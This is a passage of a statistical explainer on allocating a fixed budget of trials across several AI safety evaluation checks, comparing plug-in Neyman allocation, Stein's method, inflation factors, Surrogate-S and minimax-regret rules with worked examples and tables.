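With normal outcomes, a loss of 2.9% is a weak argument against plug-in because it is small compared with the best possible gain, which is halving the variance. Cai and Rafi agree that plug-in is preferable in this case. They also cite earlier studies which found that Neyman allocation works well with small pilots. They reply that the most recent of these studies assumes growing pilots in its theory and uses only normal outcomes in its simulations.

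In the worst case, however, the possible loss has no upper limit. Cai and Rafi prove this with an outcome that is almost constant but occasionally jumps to 1 or −1. If the pilot contains no jumps, the estimated variance is near zero, and the plug-in rule assigns almost nobody to that group. *When and How to Pilot* (2026) also attributes the loss to trusting a small variance estimate, which can happen even when the true variance isn't large. Many safety checks resemble this example. If each trial scores 0 or 1 and a model fails 5% of them, the kurtosis is about 18. A pilot with no observed failures is the extreme case and needs its own remedy.

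Cai and Rafi checked whether a small pilot would have helped in the first ten completed experiments in an economics trial registry, to see how often the even split works better for real outcomes. In nine of them, the groups' standard deviations were mostly similar. One of these nine tested whether meetings with parents improved pupils' behaviour and grades in French middle schools. For 17 of the 19 outcomes measured on individual pupils, the standard deviation in the treatment group was between 0.97 and 1.05 times that in the control group.

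The tenth looked more promising for plug-in. It offered clients of a Philippine bank a savings account that they couldn't draw on until they reached a goal. A year later, the change in savings had a standard deviation 3.13 times as large in one group as in another, far outside the range where an even split normally does better. However, a few clients had saved enormous sums, and kurtosis ranged from 67 to 310 across the groups. For plug-in to beat the even split on that comparison, the pilot would have needed about 475 of the experiment's 1,777 people. On another comparison, at six months, it would have needed more than 2,000.

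These thresholds don't transfer directly to AI checks. Cai and Rafi measure the precision of a difference between two averages, whereas the evaluator cares about power on the weakest of several checks. Safety checks may also differ more in difficulty than a treatment group differs from a control group, partly because each has its own design gap, which would strengthen the case for an unequal split. But the power-optimal split depends on variances, so it magnifies pilot errors. Similar difficulty, heavy tails and a small pilot should hurt plug-in in both settings.

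### The classical remedy for a single test

Statisticians solved a version of this problem for a single test in the 1940s. If the evaluator fixes n in advance and σ turns out larger than expected, power falls. Dantzig (1940) proved in *On the Non-Existence of Tests of "Student's" Hypothesis* that, with a fixed sample size, the only tests whose power doesn't depend on σ are trivial ones, such as flagging a model at random 5% of the time.

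Charles Stein got around this problem in his doctoral thesis, published in 1945, by letting the sample size depend on the data. The Institute of Mathematical Statistics' *Obituary* (2017) traces the work to a question from Neyman, who wanted a confidence interval of fixed width for an average when the variance is unknown. Stein's method takes a first sample, uses its variance to decide how large the second must be, and combines the two.

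In the evaluator's notation, the steps for one check are as follows.

1. Run m pilot trials and compute S.
2. Choose a number h, and continue until the total number of trials, n, equals h × S²/Δ² (or stop at m if the pilot was already large enough).
3. Average all n scores, and flag the model if the average exceeds the threshold by more than t × S/√n. Here S still comes from the pilot alone, and t is the cut-off from the t-distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom.

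For a model that exceeds the threshold by exactly Δ, the excess measured in estimated standard errors is Δ√n/S. Step 2 makes this equal to √h, whatever S turned out to be. The miss probability is then the chance that a t-distributed variable falls at or below t − √h. Since σ has dropped out, the evaluator can choose h to get any power desired. (Where the pilot was already larger than step 2 requires, power is higher still.)

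The guarantee holds on average over all possible pilots. A low S still gives the check too few trials, but using the wider t-distribution compensates for such pilots in advance. With ten pilot trials, 90% power requires h to be about 10.3, compared with 8.56 if σ were known, so the leakage check would need 1,034 trials on average instead of 857.

Clinical researchers revived the idea around 1990 as the *internal pilot*, in which a study's first patients serve as its pilot and also count in the final analysis. *Internal Pilot Studies* (Szabo, Wang and colleagues, 2012) summarises how the method developed. In 1990, Janet Wittes and Erica Brittain proposed that researchers recalculate the variance partway through a study and enlarge the study if the first guess was too low, but never shrink it. Birkett and Day argued in 1994 that shrinking should be allowed. Their simulations also showed that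 an internal pilot with about 20 degrees of freedom, roughly 21 trials for one check, gives error rates similar to those of larger pilots.

Unlike Stein's test, these designs usually end with an ordinary t-test, which can raise the false-alarm rate because the same scores determine both the sample size and the test result. Wittes, Schabenberger and colleagues (1999) calculated in *Internal pilot studies I* that the increase is often negligible, especially when the sample can only grow, but noticeable in some designs that also let it shrink. Zucker, Wittes and colleagues (1999) were surprised to find in *Internal pilot studies II* that Stein's original test was the best choice for detecting an effect of the planned size, while the newer version appeared to have more power against smaller effects.

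### Why a fixed total blocks the remedy

All these methods need a total that can grow. *How Wrong Can a Rank-Based Sample-Size Calculation Be?* makes the same point about trials with a badly chosen ratio of treated to untreated patients, where an internal pilot can fully restore the lost power but requires extra patients. *Estimating the sample size for a pilot randomised trial* describes the two possible mistakes in a single trial. If the estimated standard deviation is too low, the trial is too small to find the effect, and if it is too high, the trial uses more participants than it needs. Under a shared budget, the second mistake also reduces power, because the extra trials given to one check are taken from others.

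In *A Method for Selecting the Size of the Initial Sample*, Moshman (1958) recommended a large first sample because a small one makes the final total more variable and occasionally enormous. With ten pilot trials and a target of 90% power, a leakage estimate at its 95th percentile would require 1,944 trials for that check alone, more than the evaluator has for all four.

A lower target doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the evaluator sets h to 8, which guarantees 83% power on each check under Stein's method. The four checks together then need 8 × 225 = 1,800 trials on average, exactly the budget. But the number needed varies from pilot to pilot, with a standard deviation of about 480 trials, and it exceeds 1,800 in a little under half of pilots. When it does, the evaluator must cut every check in proportion, which means lowering h until the total fits.

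If the evaluator also spends any trials left over when the checks need fewer than 1,800, h always equals 1,800 divided by the sum of the estimated indices, which is the plug-in split. Stein's guarantee requires choosing h in advance, but h now depends on the pilot errors of all four checks. A noisy estimate for leakage can therefore change the power of the dishonesty check, even if the dishonesty pilot was perfect.

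Birkett and Day's figure of 20 degrees of freedom comes from clinical trials that could recruit more patients when the variance turned out high, so it doesn't show that about 20 pilot trials per check are enough under a fixed budget. With 20 pilot trials per check, one check's variance estimate can still easily be twice another's, even when their true variances are equal.

An evaluator who can buy more trials or extend access to the model should do so, since only that fully solves the problem of an unknown variance. Otherwise, the options are to make the pilot larger or to change how the split uses the pilot's variance estimates, for instance by inflating them first.

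## Correcting the split by inflating pilot estimates

The most direct protection against variance estimates that are too low is to multiply each pilot estimate by an *inflation factor*, k, before computing the split. Clinical statisticians worked out how large k should be for a single trial, but using their answer usually doesn't change the split when several checks share a fixed budget.

### The correction for a single test

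Browne (1995), in *On the use of a pilot sample for sample size determination*, proposed planning a trial with an upper confidence limit for the standard deviation instead of the pilot estimate itself. An 80% upper limit is a figure that lies above the true value in 80% of pilots. For the variance of normally distributed scores, it equals the pilot estimate multiplied by

**k = (m − 1)/χ²**

where m is the number of pilot trials and χ² is the value that a chi-squared variable with m − 1 degrees of freedom falls below 20% of the time. With ten pilot trials that value is 5.38, so k is 9/5.38, or 1.67. A 95% limit would make it 2.71. The leakage check, which needs 857 trials for 90% power, would get about 1,430 on average with the 80% limit.

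In Browne's simulations, the proportion of trials planned this way that reached their intended power was at least as high as the confidence level. Kieser and Wassmer (1996) then examined the result analytically in *On the Use of the Upper Confidence Limit for the Variance*. The method works because a trial is large enough whenever the inflated variance is at least as high as the true one, and k is chosen so that this happens in 80% of pilots.

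Stein's method, which achieves the desired power only on average, needs a smaller factor (about 1.20 for ten pilot trials and 90% power). Julious and Owen later proposed a similarly small correction for clinical trials. *Estimating the sample size for a pilot randomised trial* compares their correction with the upper limits for pilots with two groups of patients.

| Patients in the pilot | Factor from 80% limit | Factor from 95% limit | Julious and Owen's factor (90% power) |
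|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.40 | 1.92 | 1.16 |
| 50 | 1.21 | 1.45 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 1.14 | 1.29 | 1.03 |

Using an upper limit makes most trials larger than they need to be (four in five with an 80% limit). *Sample size requirements to estimate key design parameters* concludes that a larger pilot is a much more efficient protection than an inflated estimate. A larger pilot also lowers the inflation factor. Kieser and Wassmer found that, with the 80% limit, a pilot of 20 to 40 patients minimizes the combined size of pilot and main trial when the main trial has between 80 and 250 patients.

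Researchers still use the correction. *Interactive Internet-Based Motivational Interviewing Training for HIV Counseling Support Staff*, a trial protocol, provides for at least 80% power even if the standard deviations are at their 90% limits. But like Stein's method, the correction works by enlarging the study.

### Why a common factor changes nothing

Under a fixed budget, the split depends only on the ratios between the estimated indices, so a factor that every check shares cancels out. The single-test factor depends only on the confidence level and pilot size, so checks with pilots of the same size always get the same factor.

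The pilot that estimated the leakage index at 37 instead of 100 led to 411 trials for that check. Multiplying all four estimates by 1.67 raises leakage to 62 and the total from 162 to 271, so leakage's share of the total is unchanged and it still gets 411 trials.

The factors differ if the pilots differ in size. With ten pilot trials on leakage and 50 on each of the other checks, the 80% limits give factors of 1.67 for leakage and 1.21 for the others, which shifts trials towards leakage because its estimate is less certain. If the pilots are the same size, the evaluator needs another reason to inflate one check's estimate more than another's.

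### Three ways to choose unequal factors

Yang and colleagues look for that reason in the goal of the split. Once the evaluator has divided the trials, some check has the highest miss probability. The *excess* is the difference between that probability and the lowest value the evaluator could have reached by knowing every variance, which was 12% in the four-check example. The excess varies from pilot to pilot, so "as small as possible" can mean different things. Yang and colleagues offer three versions:

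- **Tolerance:** fix a confidence level, such as 70%, and choose the factors that give the smallest excess the split will stay within in 70% of pilots.
- **Confidence:** fix the largest acceptable excess, and choose the factors that make staying within it as likely as possible.
- **Expectation:** choose the factors that minimise the average excess over all pilots.

An evaluator who has promised at least 80% power on every check would naturally use the confidence version. The promise allows a miss probability of up to 20%, and the best achievable is 12%, so the allowable excess is 8 percentage points. The expectation version better suits an organisation that tests many models and cares about its long-run record. It is less suitable for one high-stakes release, since a good average can include some very bad splits.

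### The exact solution for two checks

With two checks, only the ratio of the factors matters, and Yang and colleagues derive the best ratio exactly for the first two criteria. Suppose the evaluator has only the leakage check, with an index of 100, and the agent check, with an index of 25. Each check gets ten pilot trials, and the two share 1,000 trials in the main phase. If the variances were known, the leakage check would get 800 of those trials and the agent check 200, giving both 88% power.

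With ten pilot trials per check, the ratio of the two estimation errors lies between 1/2.05 and 2.05 in 70% of pilots. At one extreme, leakage looks 2.05 times too easy relative to the agent check. It then gets as many trials per unit of difficulty as it would if the two indices added up to 100 + 2.05 × 25 = 151 instead of 125, and its power falls to 82%. At the other, the agent check looks too easy by the same ratio. It gets as many trials per unit of difficulty as it would if the indices added up to 25 + 2.05 × 100 = 230, and its power falls to 67%.

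As with four checks, the same error does much more damage to the easier one, whose fair share of the budget is small. The remedy is to inflate the easier check's estimate more, by a relative factor x that makes the two bad cases equally bad:

100 + 2.05 × 25 × x = 25 + 2.05 × 100/x

The solution is x = 1.40. Both sides then equal about 172, which means at least 78% power on both checks in 70% of pilots. In general form, with a₁ and a₂ for the two indices and F for the upper end of the error ratio's range, the result is

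**D = ½ [a₁ + a₂ + √((a₁ − a₂)² + 4a₁a₂F²)]**

**k₁/k₂ = √[a₂(D − a₂) / (a₁(D − a₁))]**

where D is the effective total difficulty (here 172) and the highest miss probability is Φ(z − √(N/D)). For a confidence level of 70%, F is the 85th percentile of the F distribution, which leaves 15% of pilots beyond each end of the range. If the two checks are equally hard, the formula gives a ratio of 1 and the plug-in split is already the best of its kind. Yang and colleagues also prove that the easier check should get the larger factor under the expectation criterion, although that version has no closed formula.

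The plug-in split already reaches 76% power on both checks in 70% of pilots, so even the ideal inflation factor adds only two points.

| Pilot trials per check | Relative factor for the easier check | Power reached in 70% of pilots, plug-in | The same, with the ideal factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 76% | 78% |
| 20 | 1.28 | 81% | 82% |
| 50 | 1.18 | 84% | 85% |

Enlarging the pilot raises power more than inflating its estimates does. Suppose the pilot trials come out of the 1,000 and the evaluator discards their scores afterwards. A pilot of 50 trials per check leaves 900, and splitting those without correction still gives 80% power. A pilot of ten per check leaves 980, and splitting those with the ideal inflation factor gives 77%. This agrees with the clinical advice to prefer a larger pilot over an inflated estimate.

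Raising the confidence level increases the relative factor, which approaches the square root of the ratio between the indices as the level approaches 100%. Here the limit is √(100/25) = 2, which would make the corrected indices 100 and 50. The split would then be proportional to σ/Δ instead of (σ/Δ)², so even the most cautious correction goes only part of the way towards an even split.

### Surrogate-S

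The two-check formula requires the true indices, which the evaluator doesn't know, and no such formula exists for three or more checks. Finding the best factors by brute force would require simulating thousands of pilots for every combination of factors. Yang and colleagues instead solve an easier problem whose solution should be similar, and call the procedure Surrogate-S. Its steps for the tolerance criterion at 70% confidence are as follows.

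1. Run the pilot and compute each check's estimated index, S²/Δ².
2. Give each check its own confidence level, c. This defines an interval around S² that contains the true variance with probability c. Let κ be the upper end of the interval divided by the lower end, so that a wider interval has a higher κ.
3. Choose the levels that make the sum of κ × (estimated index) as small as possible, on the condition that all the levels multiplied together come to at least 70%.
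4. Set each check's factor k to the upper end of its interval divided by S².
5. Multiply the estimated indices by these factors and divide the trials in proportion to the results.

The sum in step 3 comes from a worst-case argument. If every interval contains its true variance, the highest miss probability is at most Φ(z − √(N/Σκa)), where a is the true index. A smaller sum lowers this bound, and the condition on the levels ensures that the bound holds in at least 70% of pilots. After a change of variables, step 3 is a *convex program*, meaning that any solution that can't be improved by small changes is the best one overall. Standard software solves it quickly, even for hundreds of checks.

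For the confidence criterion, the evaluator fixes the ceiling and maximizes the product of the levels. For the expectation criterion, they solve step 3 for a range of joint confidence levels and keep the best solution.

Step 3 again favours the easier checks, because a wide interval adds little to the sum when the index is small. An easy check therefore gets a high confidence level, and so a large factor. Suppose the pilot for the original four checks happened to give exactly the right variances.

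| Check | Index | Confidence level | Factor k | Corrected index | Trials (plug-in split) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leakage | 100 | 87% | 2.50 | 250 | 724 (800) |
| Harmful compliance | 64 | 90% | 2.75 | 176 | 510 (512) |
| Dishonesty | 36 | 94% | 3.10 | 111 | 324 (288) |
| Unsafe agent actions | 25 | 95% | 3.34 | 83 | 242 (200) |

Most of each factor cancels, even though the factors look large. The net correction moves 76 trials away from the leakage check, nearly all of them to the two easiest checks.

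An evaluator could reasonably use the factors from the easier problem, but its ceiling on the miss probability is too loose to be useful. In the two-check example, the relative factor is about 1.35, close to the ideal 1.40. The ceiling is about 57%, although the exact calculation shows that 22% is achievable.

### The correction as shrinkage

In the table above, the hardest check goes from four times as difficult as the easiest to three times. Surrogate-S always compresses the differences between estimated indices in this way when the pilots are of equal size. Statisticians call this kind of adjustment *shrinkage*. It moves noisy estimates closer together because the most extreme ones are likely to be partly luck. The direction of the adjustment fits Cai and Rafi's finding that, with two groups, a small pilot tends to push the split too far from even.

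Shrinkage explains what the procedure can and can't repair. The next table shows the procedure applied to the distorted pilots from the previous section, with ten pilot trials per check and 1,800 trials to divide.

| Error in the pilot (other estimates exact) | Lowest power, plug-in | Lowest power, Surrogate-S |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 85% |
| Leakage variance at its 5th percentile | 65% | 66% |
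| Leakage variance at its 95th percentile | 77% | 81% |
| Agent variance at its 5th percentile | 55% | 70% |

The large gain comes when the pilot underestimates the agent check. Its estimated index drops from 25 to about 9, far below the others, so Surrogate-S applies an inflation factor of about 4, which gives the check 118 trials instead of 80.

Inflating the pilot estimates barely corrects an equally bad underestimate for leakage. Leakage's estimated index of 37 falls between the 36 for dishonesty and the 64 for harmful compliance, so it doesn't look extreme. Leakage gains only 12 trials and still has less power than the 68% it would have under an even split. No method that relies on the pilot variances alone could do much better, because a hard check whose pilot variance happened to be low looks the same as a moderately easy one. The evaluator would need other evidence, such as the variance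 of the same check on an earlier model.

Shrinkage also reduces power when the pilot is accurate, here by three points on leakage. The loss is about the same when the pilot overestimates the agent check's variance, because Surrogate-S then takes trials from leakage, which already has too few.

### The simulation results

Yang and colleagues tested Surrogate-S against the plug-in split in one simulation for each criterion.

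| Measure | Plug-in | Surrogate-S |
|---|---|---|
| Excess miss probability that 70% of runs stayed within | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Share of runs with an excess of at most 0.20 | 37.0% | 97.8% |
| Average excess | 0.23 | 0.09 |

These are big improvements. In the second row, a goal that the plug-in split usually missed became one that Surrogate-S nearly always met.

They are also much larger than anything in the two-check example, where even the ideal factor lowers the excess at 70% confidence only from about 0.12 to 0.10. The paper gives the 70% confidence level and the 0.20 tolerance for these three simulations but omits the number of experiments, the total number of users, the size of the pilots and the ranges of σ and Δ. Without these details, nobody can repeat the simulations exactly or judge how closely they resemble a set of safety checks.

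A likely explanation is that the simulated portfolios were large and very uneven. For example, suppose a portfolio has 49 easy checks with an index of 10 each, one hard check with an index of 10,000, and a total budget of 8 trials per unit of difficulty. With ten pilot trials per check, the lowest of the 49 easy estimates will typically be about a quarter of its true value, and the plug-in split will give that check only about 41% power. Multiplying all the easy estimates by 4 raises its power to 85%. The hard check's power falls only from 88% to 84%, because the easy checks used less than 5% of the budget to begin with. In the four-check example, the two easiest checks already account for more than a quarter of the total difficulty, so giving them extra trials reduces the other checks' power more.

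Surprisingly, Surrogate-S, which tunes the factors using only the pilot estimates, often did better than a version Yang and colleagues tuned with the true standard deviations. Shrinkage may explain why. A check whose variance is underestimated looks easier and therefore gets a larger factor, which undoes part of the error. Factors based on the true variances don't make this correction because they don't change with the pilot estimates. When the pilot underestimates the agent check's variance in the four-check example, factors based on the true variances raise its power from 55% to about 63%, compared with 70% for factors based on the estimates.

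This apparent advantage has no proof. The theorems relating the easier problem to the original criteria all assume that the factors are tuned on the true variances. When the same pilot scores determine both the estimates and their factors, the 70% guarantee no longer follows, and only the simulations support Surrogate-S. No independent test of the procedure on AI evaluations or real A/B tests seems to have appeared since the paper came out in March 2026.

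### When the assumptions fail

The factors come from the chi-squared distribution and so assume normally distributed scores. The central limit theorem, which Yang and colleagues cite to defend this assumption, makes the average score approximately normal in large samples but does not justify using the chi-squared distribution for the sample variance. *asympTest* (2009), which describes a software package for large-sample tests, shows that the chi-squared result is wrong for non-normal data even when the sample is large. In large samples, the variance of the sample variance is (kurtosis − 1)/2 times what the chi-squared distribution implies. That ratio is 1 for normal scores, 4 for exponential scores, which have a long right tail, and 0.4 for scores spread evenly over a range.

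For a pass-or-fail check with a 5% failure rate, kurtosis is about 18 and the ratio is about 8.5. A pilot of 100 trials therefore estimates the variance about as precisely as a dozen normally distributed scores would. Surrogate-S would treat the trials as 100 normally distributed scores and correct far too little. Inflation also can't help a pilot with no failures, because multiplying an estimated variance of zero by any factor still gives zero.

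Repeated runs on the same prompt cause a similar problem. The formula counts every pilot trial as separate evidence, but ten runs on two prompts may provide little information about how scores vary across prompts, in which case the factors would again be too small.

Dependence between checks is less worrying. Surrogate-S multiplies the checks' confidence levels, which is valid if the errors in the pilot estimates are independent. They may not be, because all the checks test the same model. Without independence, the guaranteed joint confidence in the four-check example would fall from 70% to 66%, still assuming factors tuned on the true variances. Related errors can also help, because any error that all the estimates share cancels out of the split.

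A pilot estimate can also be wrong for reasons that no confidence limit covers. *Sample size requirements to estimate key design parameters* cites a review of published clinical trials in which the planners had underestimated the variation for 80% of outcomes. A quarter of the trials would have needed five times as many participants. Skewed estimates from small pilots can't explain all of this, because they are too low only slightly more than half the time. An evaluator faces a similar danger if the pilot prompts are easier or more alike than those in the main phase.

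Even when every assumption holds, correcting the pilot estimates may not make them worth using. In the two-check example, an even split gives the leakage check 72% power regardless of the pilot results. With the ideal factor, an evaluator can be 70% confident of at least 78% power, but 90% confident of only at least 68%. An evaluator who wants 90% confidence would therefore do better to ignore the pilot and give each check 500 trials.

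## Staying near an even split until the pilot justifies leaving it

Ignoring the pilot protects the evaluator from its errors but also discards its useful information. The evaluator can compromise by starting from an even split and moving away from it only as far as the pilot evidence requires. Juan Yamin's *When and How to Pilot* develops such a rule, called *Conditional Minimax Regret*, for field experiments with a treatment group and a control group.

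### The rule for two groups

The experimenter wants to estimate accurately the difference between the treatment and control groups' averages. If a share π of participants is in the treatment group, the variance of the estimate is proportional to σ₁²/π + σ₀²/(1 − π), where σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations in the treatment and control groups. Neyman's share, σ₁/(σ₁ + σ₀), minimizes this expression, giving (σ₁ + σ₀)². *Regret* is the excess over that minimum, which measures the precision lost by not knowing the two standard deviations. For outcomes between 0 and 1, the rule works as follows.

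1. Compute the pilot standard deviation S in each group.
2. Put an interval of S ± √(2 ln(1/b)/(m − 1)) around it, where m is the number of pilot observations in the group and b is the permitted chance of error at each end. With four ends and 95% confidence overall, b is 1.25%.
3. Cut the interval off at 0 and 0.5, since the standard deviation can't lie outside that range.
4. Apply Neyman's formula to the midpoints of the two intervals.

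Suppose each group has 100 pilot observations and the pilot standard deviations are 0.02 and 0.40, with a margin of about 0.30 on either side of each estimate. The plug-in rule would give the first group 5% of the participants. The intervals run from 0 to 0.32 and from 0.10 to 0.50, with midpoints of 0.16 and 0.30, so Yamin's rule gives the first group 35%.

The midpoints come from a worst-case argument. For any split, regret is highest at one of two extremes. Either the first group is as noisy as its interval allows and the second as quiet, or the reverse. Moving the split to reduce regret at one extreme raises it at the other, and the midpoint formula makes the two equal. Their common value is the *certificate*, a limit that the true regret exceeds in at most 5% of pilots. If the intervals run from l₁ to u₁ and from l₀ to u₀, then

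**certificate = (u₁u₀ − l₁l₀)² / [(l₁ + u₁)(l₀ + u₀)]**

In the example this is about 0.13. Without a pilot, an even split can guarantee only 0.25.

The rule pulls the split towards even only because it cuts off the intervals at 0 and 0.5. If an interval fits inside that range, its midpoint is S, and when both intervals fit, the rule gives the plug-in split. This takes at least 142 pilot observations per group. In a very small pilot, every interval covers the whole range, so the split stays even. A pilot needs at least 72 observations in total before it can move the split away from even.

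Minimising regret doesn't require this much caution. Yamin proves that the rule with the lowest worst-case expected regret would sometimes depart from the even split after just two observations per group. However, nobody knows how to compute that rule, because it must account for every possible pilot from every possible distribution of outcomes. The conditional version uses the actual pilot's results and accounts only for the variances they haven't ruled out.

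### Why a fixed limit on extreme splits is a blunter remedy

A simpler precaution is *trimming*, which keeps every group's share above a fixed minimum, such as 10%, so that no group ends up empty. But the experimenter chooses the minimum before seeing any data, so it can't depend on how much the pilot revealed. A low minimum still allows a small pilot to produce a split far from the best one, while a high minimum reduces precision when a large pilot has reliably shown that a group needs a smaller share.

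Yamin tested a 10% minimum in simulations with two groups and a pilot of 30. On average, the minimum raised the variance of the estimate by 2% to 65%, depending on the experiment, while an even split never raised it by more than 0.84%.

The four-check example has the same weakness. Suppose the evaluator guarantees every check at least 180 of the 1,800 trials. If the pilot underestimates the agent check's variance as badly as in the earlier example, this minimum raises the check from about 80 trials to 180 and its power from 55% to 85%. If the pilot underestimates the leakage check's variance instead, the minimum has no effect, because that check already gets 411 trials, and its power is still only 65%.

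### Results in four field experiments

To test the rule on realistic data, Yamin built nine simulated test cases from four published experiments. The experiments studied a school deworming programme, job applications under white-sounding or Black-sounding names, payments for collecting HIV test results, and reference letters for job seekers. Seven cases had two groups, one had four payment levels and a control group, and one divided participants by gender as well as treatment. For each case and pilot size, Yamin simulated 500 pilots and measured each rule's loss, which is how much it raised the variance above that of the ideal split. A 1% loss means the experiment would need 1% more participants to match the ideal split.

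With a pilot of 30, the plug-in rule had an infinite mean loss in six of the nine cases. This means that in at least one of the 500 pilots, all the outcomes in some group were identical, so the rule gave that group nobody in the main phase. The table shows three of the cases.

| Case | Split without pilot information | Plug-in, pilot of 30 | Yamin's rule, pilot of 30 | Plug-in, pilot of 500 | Yamin's rule, pilot of 500 |
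|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job applications, two groups | 0.84% | Infinite | 0.84% | 0.48% | 0.44% |
| HIV payments, five groups | 1.76% | Infinite | 1.76% | 0.41% | 0.34% |
| Reference letters, by gender | 5.59% | 72% | 5.59% | 3.86% | 2.94% |

The mean loss under Yamin's rule was never more than 0.09 percentage points above that of the no-information split. With a pilot of 500, Yamin's rule captured 81% of the possible gain in the five-group case and 47% in the reference-letter case, compared with 77% and 31% for plug-in. At that pilot size, plug-in was slightly ahead in two of the seven two-group cases.

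The figure of 0.09 applies only to the cautious intervals described above. Yamin also tried sharper intervals designed for yes-or-no outcomes, which let the split move after a much smaller pilot. These cut the loss from 1.76% to 1.21% in the five-group case with a pilot of 100, but raised it from 0.84% to 2.10% in the job-application case. An evaluator who uses the sharper intervals to react earlier therefore gives up the near-total protection of the cautious ones.

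Experimenters rarely use pilots to decide how to divide participants. Of the 10,905 trials that economists registered with the American Economic Association between 2016 and 2025, 991 reported a pilot, but only 24 reported using one for this purpose, and none of those used Neyman's formula. The simulations suggest that two-group experiments lose little by not using pilots this way, since even perfect knowledge of the variances would have saved less than 1% of the sample.

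### How much an uneven split can gain

With two groups, the ideal split can at most halve the variance, but the maximum reduction grows with the number of groups. Yamin shows that when K treatments share one control group, the ideal split can reduce the variance by a factor of up to K + √K, which is 6 for four treatments. With S equally large strata (subgroups such as schools or regions), the maximum factor is 2S, or 20 for ten strata.

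Leaving an even split often gains more under the worst-check objective. To reach the same power on the weakest check, an even split needs more trials than the power-optimal split, and the ratio between them is the highest difficulty index divided by the mean index. In the four-check example, that ratio is 100/56.25, or 1.78. For two checks with equal design gaps, one with twice the other's standard deviation, it would be 1.6. A two-group experiment with the same standard deviations would need only 11% more participants under an even split, because precision on one average can partly make up for imprecision on the other. An evaluator therefore has a much stronger reason than most economists to use a pilot to set the split.

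### Extending the rule to the worst check

Yamin's general method requires a loss that is linear in the variances, but the worst-check objective is nonlinear in them. The extension below is a new, unpublished derivation that nobody has tested on real checks.

Let pᵢ be check i's share of the trials and aᵢ its difficulty index. The highest miss probability depends on the largest value of aᵢ/pᵢ, which is the effective total difficulty D of the previous section. The power-optimal split makes D equal to A, the sum of the indices. Regret is therefore D − A. Now suppose the pilot gives each index a lower limit Lᵢ and an upper limit Uᵢ. The split with the lowest worst-case regret is

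**pᵢ = Uᵢ / (t + Uᵢ + the sum of the other checks' L)**

where t is the number that makes the shares add up to one. It is also the bound on regret.

To prove this for any split, we start with the regret when check i is the weakest, which is aᵢ/pᵢ − A, or aᵢ(1/pᵢ − 1) minus the sum of the other indices. Regret rises with aᵢ, because pᵢ is less than one, and falls as any other index rises. It is therefore greatest when check i is at its upper limit and all the others are at their lower limits, where it equals Uᵢ/pᵢ − Uᵢ minus the sum of the other lower limits. Setting this equal to t for every check and solving for pᵢ gives the formula. No other split has a lower worst-case regret, because it would give at least one check fewer trials and push that check's worst case above t.

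The formula gives the correct split at both extremes. If the pilot determines every index exactly, then L = U = a, t is zero, and the result is the power-optimal split. If the pilot provides no information and all the checks have the same upper limit, the split is even.

When the design gaps are unequal, however, the formula splits the budget unevenly even if the pilot provides no information, because the evaluator still knows the gaps. The variance of a score between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.25, so the index can't exceed 0.25/Δ². Its upper limits are therefore 625 for leakage, 100 for harmful compliance, 100 for dishonesty and 31 for agent actions. With lower limits of zero, the formula assigns these checks 1,040, 323, 323 and 114 trials, respectively. The lowest power is 69%, about the same as the 68% under an even split, but the check with the lowest power is now agent actions instead of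 leakage.

Suppose next that each check has ten pilot trials with normally distributed scores. The 90% confidence interval for each true variance then runs from 0.53 to 2.71 times its estimate. All four intervals contain their true variances in about 66% of pilots, close to the 70% used earlier for Surrogate-S, the procedure for choosing inflation factors. The table assumes that the pilot estimated every variance correctly, and it caps the upper limits as above.

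| Check | Index | Limits L and U | Trials (power), regret as a difference | Trials (power), regret as a ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leakage | 100 | 53 and 271 | 838 (89%) | 702 (84%) |
| Harmful compliance | 64 | 34 and 100 | 419 (82%) | 471 (86%) |
| Dishonesty | 36 | 19 and 97 | 397 (95%) | 430 (97%) |
| Unsafe agent actions | 25 | 13 and 31 | 146 (78%) | 197 (88%) |

The fourth column uses the formula above with t = 244, which leaves the agent check with only 78% power. This is partly because regret is measured as a difference, so 80 extra units of difficulty count the same whether the ideal total is 150 or 500. But power depends on the ratio D/A, the factor by which the budget would have to grow to make up for a bad split.

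The shares in the last column minimise the worst ratio. The worst case is again at a corner, because aᵢ/(pᵢA) also rises with aᵢ and falls as the other indices rise. Each check's score is Uᵢ divided by the sum of Uᵢ and the other checks' lower limits, and its share is proportional to that score. The scores add up to the bound on D/A, which is 2.06 here, so the evaluator might need up to 2.06 times the ideal number of trials. The actual figure is 1.14. This version also returns exactly to an even split when all the lower limits are zero, whatever the design gaps.

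The next table applies both versions to the distorted pilots from the earlier sections. An even split would give 68% in every row.

| Error in the pilot (other estimates exact) | Lowest power, plug-in | Surrogate-S | Regret as a difference | Regret as a ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 85% | 78% | 84% |
| Leakage variance at its 5th percentile | 65% | 66% | 74% | 73% |
| Leakage variance at its 95th percentile | 77% | 81% | 68% | 81% |
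| Agent variance at its 5th percentile | 55% | 70% | 71% | 82% |

The ratio version does best overall. It loses four points of power when the pilot is accurate, but it beats the even split in all four rows. Some of its advantage comes from the cap on the variance, which Surrogate-S doesn't use. Without the cap, its figures would be 80%, 68%, 86% and 80%, which is still a large improvement when the pilot underestimates the agent check. But this comparison uses four hand-picked pilots with one error each. A proper one would need thousands of simulated pilots in which all the estimates are wrong.

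### How large the pilot should be

For two groups, Yamin recommends a pilot of about n^(2/3) observations in total, where n is the whole budget. That is 72 for a budget of 600, 100 for 1,000 and 466 for 10,000.

The exponent comes from balancing two losses. The experimenter splits the m pilot observations evenly before knowing anything, so the loss from them grows in proportion to m. Any error in the split the pilot recommends adds to the loss on the remaining observations, and in the worst case this regret per observation shrinks only as 1/√m. The total loss is lowest when m is roughly proportional to n/√m, and therefore to n^(2/3). With a pilot of fixed size, or one that takes a fixed percentage of the budget, the loss grows faster with n.

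The proof concerns the worst-case variance of a difference between two averages. It fixes the rate of growth but not the exact number, so it doesn't show that 100 is better than 60 or 200 for a budget of 1,000. *Adaptive Neyman Allocation* recommends about √n for the first of two stages, or 32 out of 1,000. Yamin's analysis helps reconcile the two answers. When neither group's outcomes are almost constant, regret shrinks as 1/m, and balancing the losses then gives √n.

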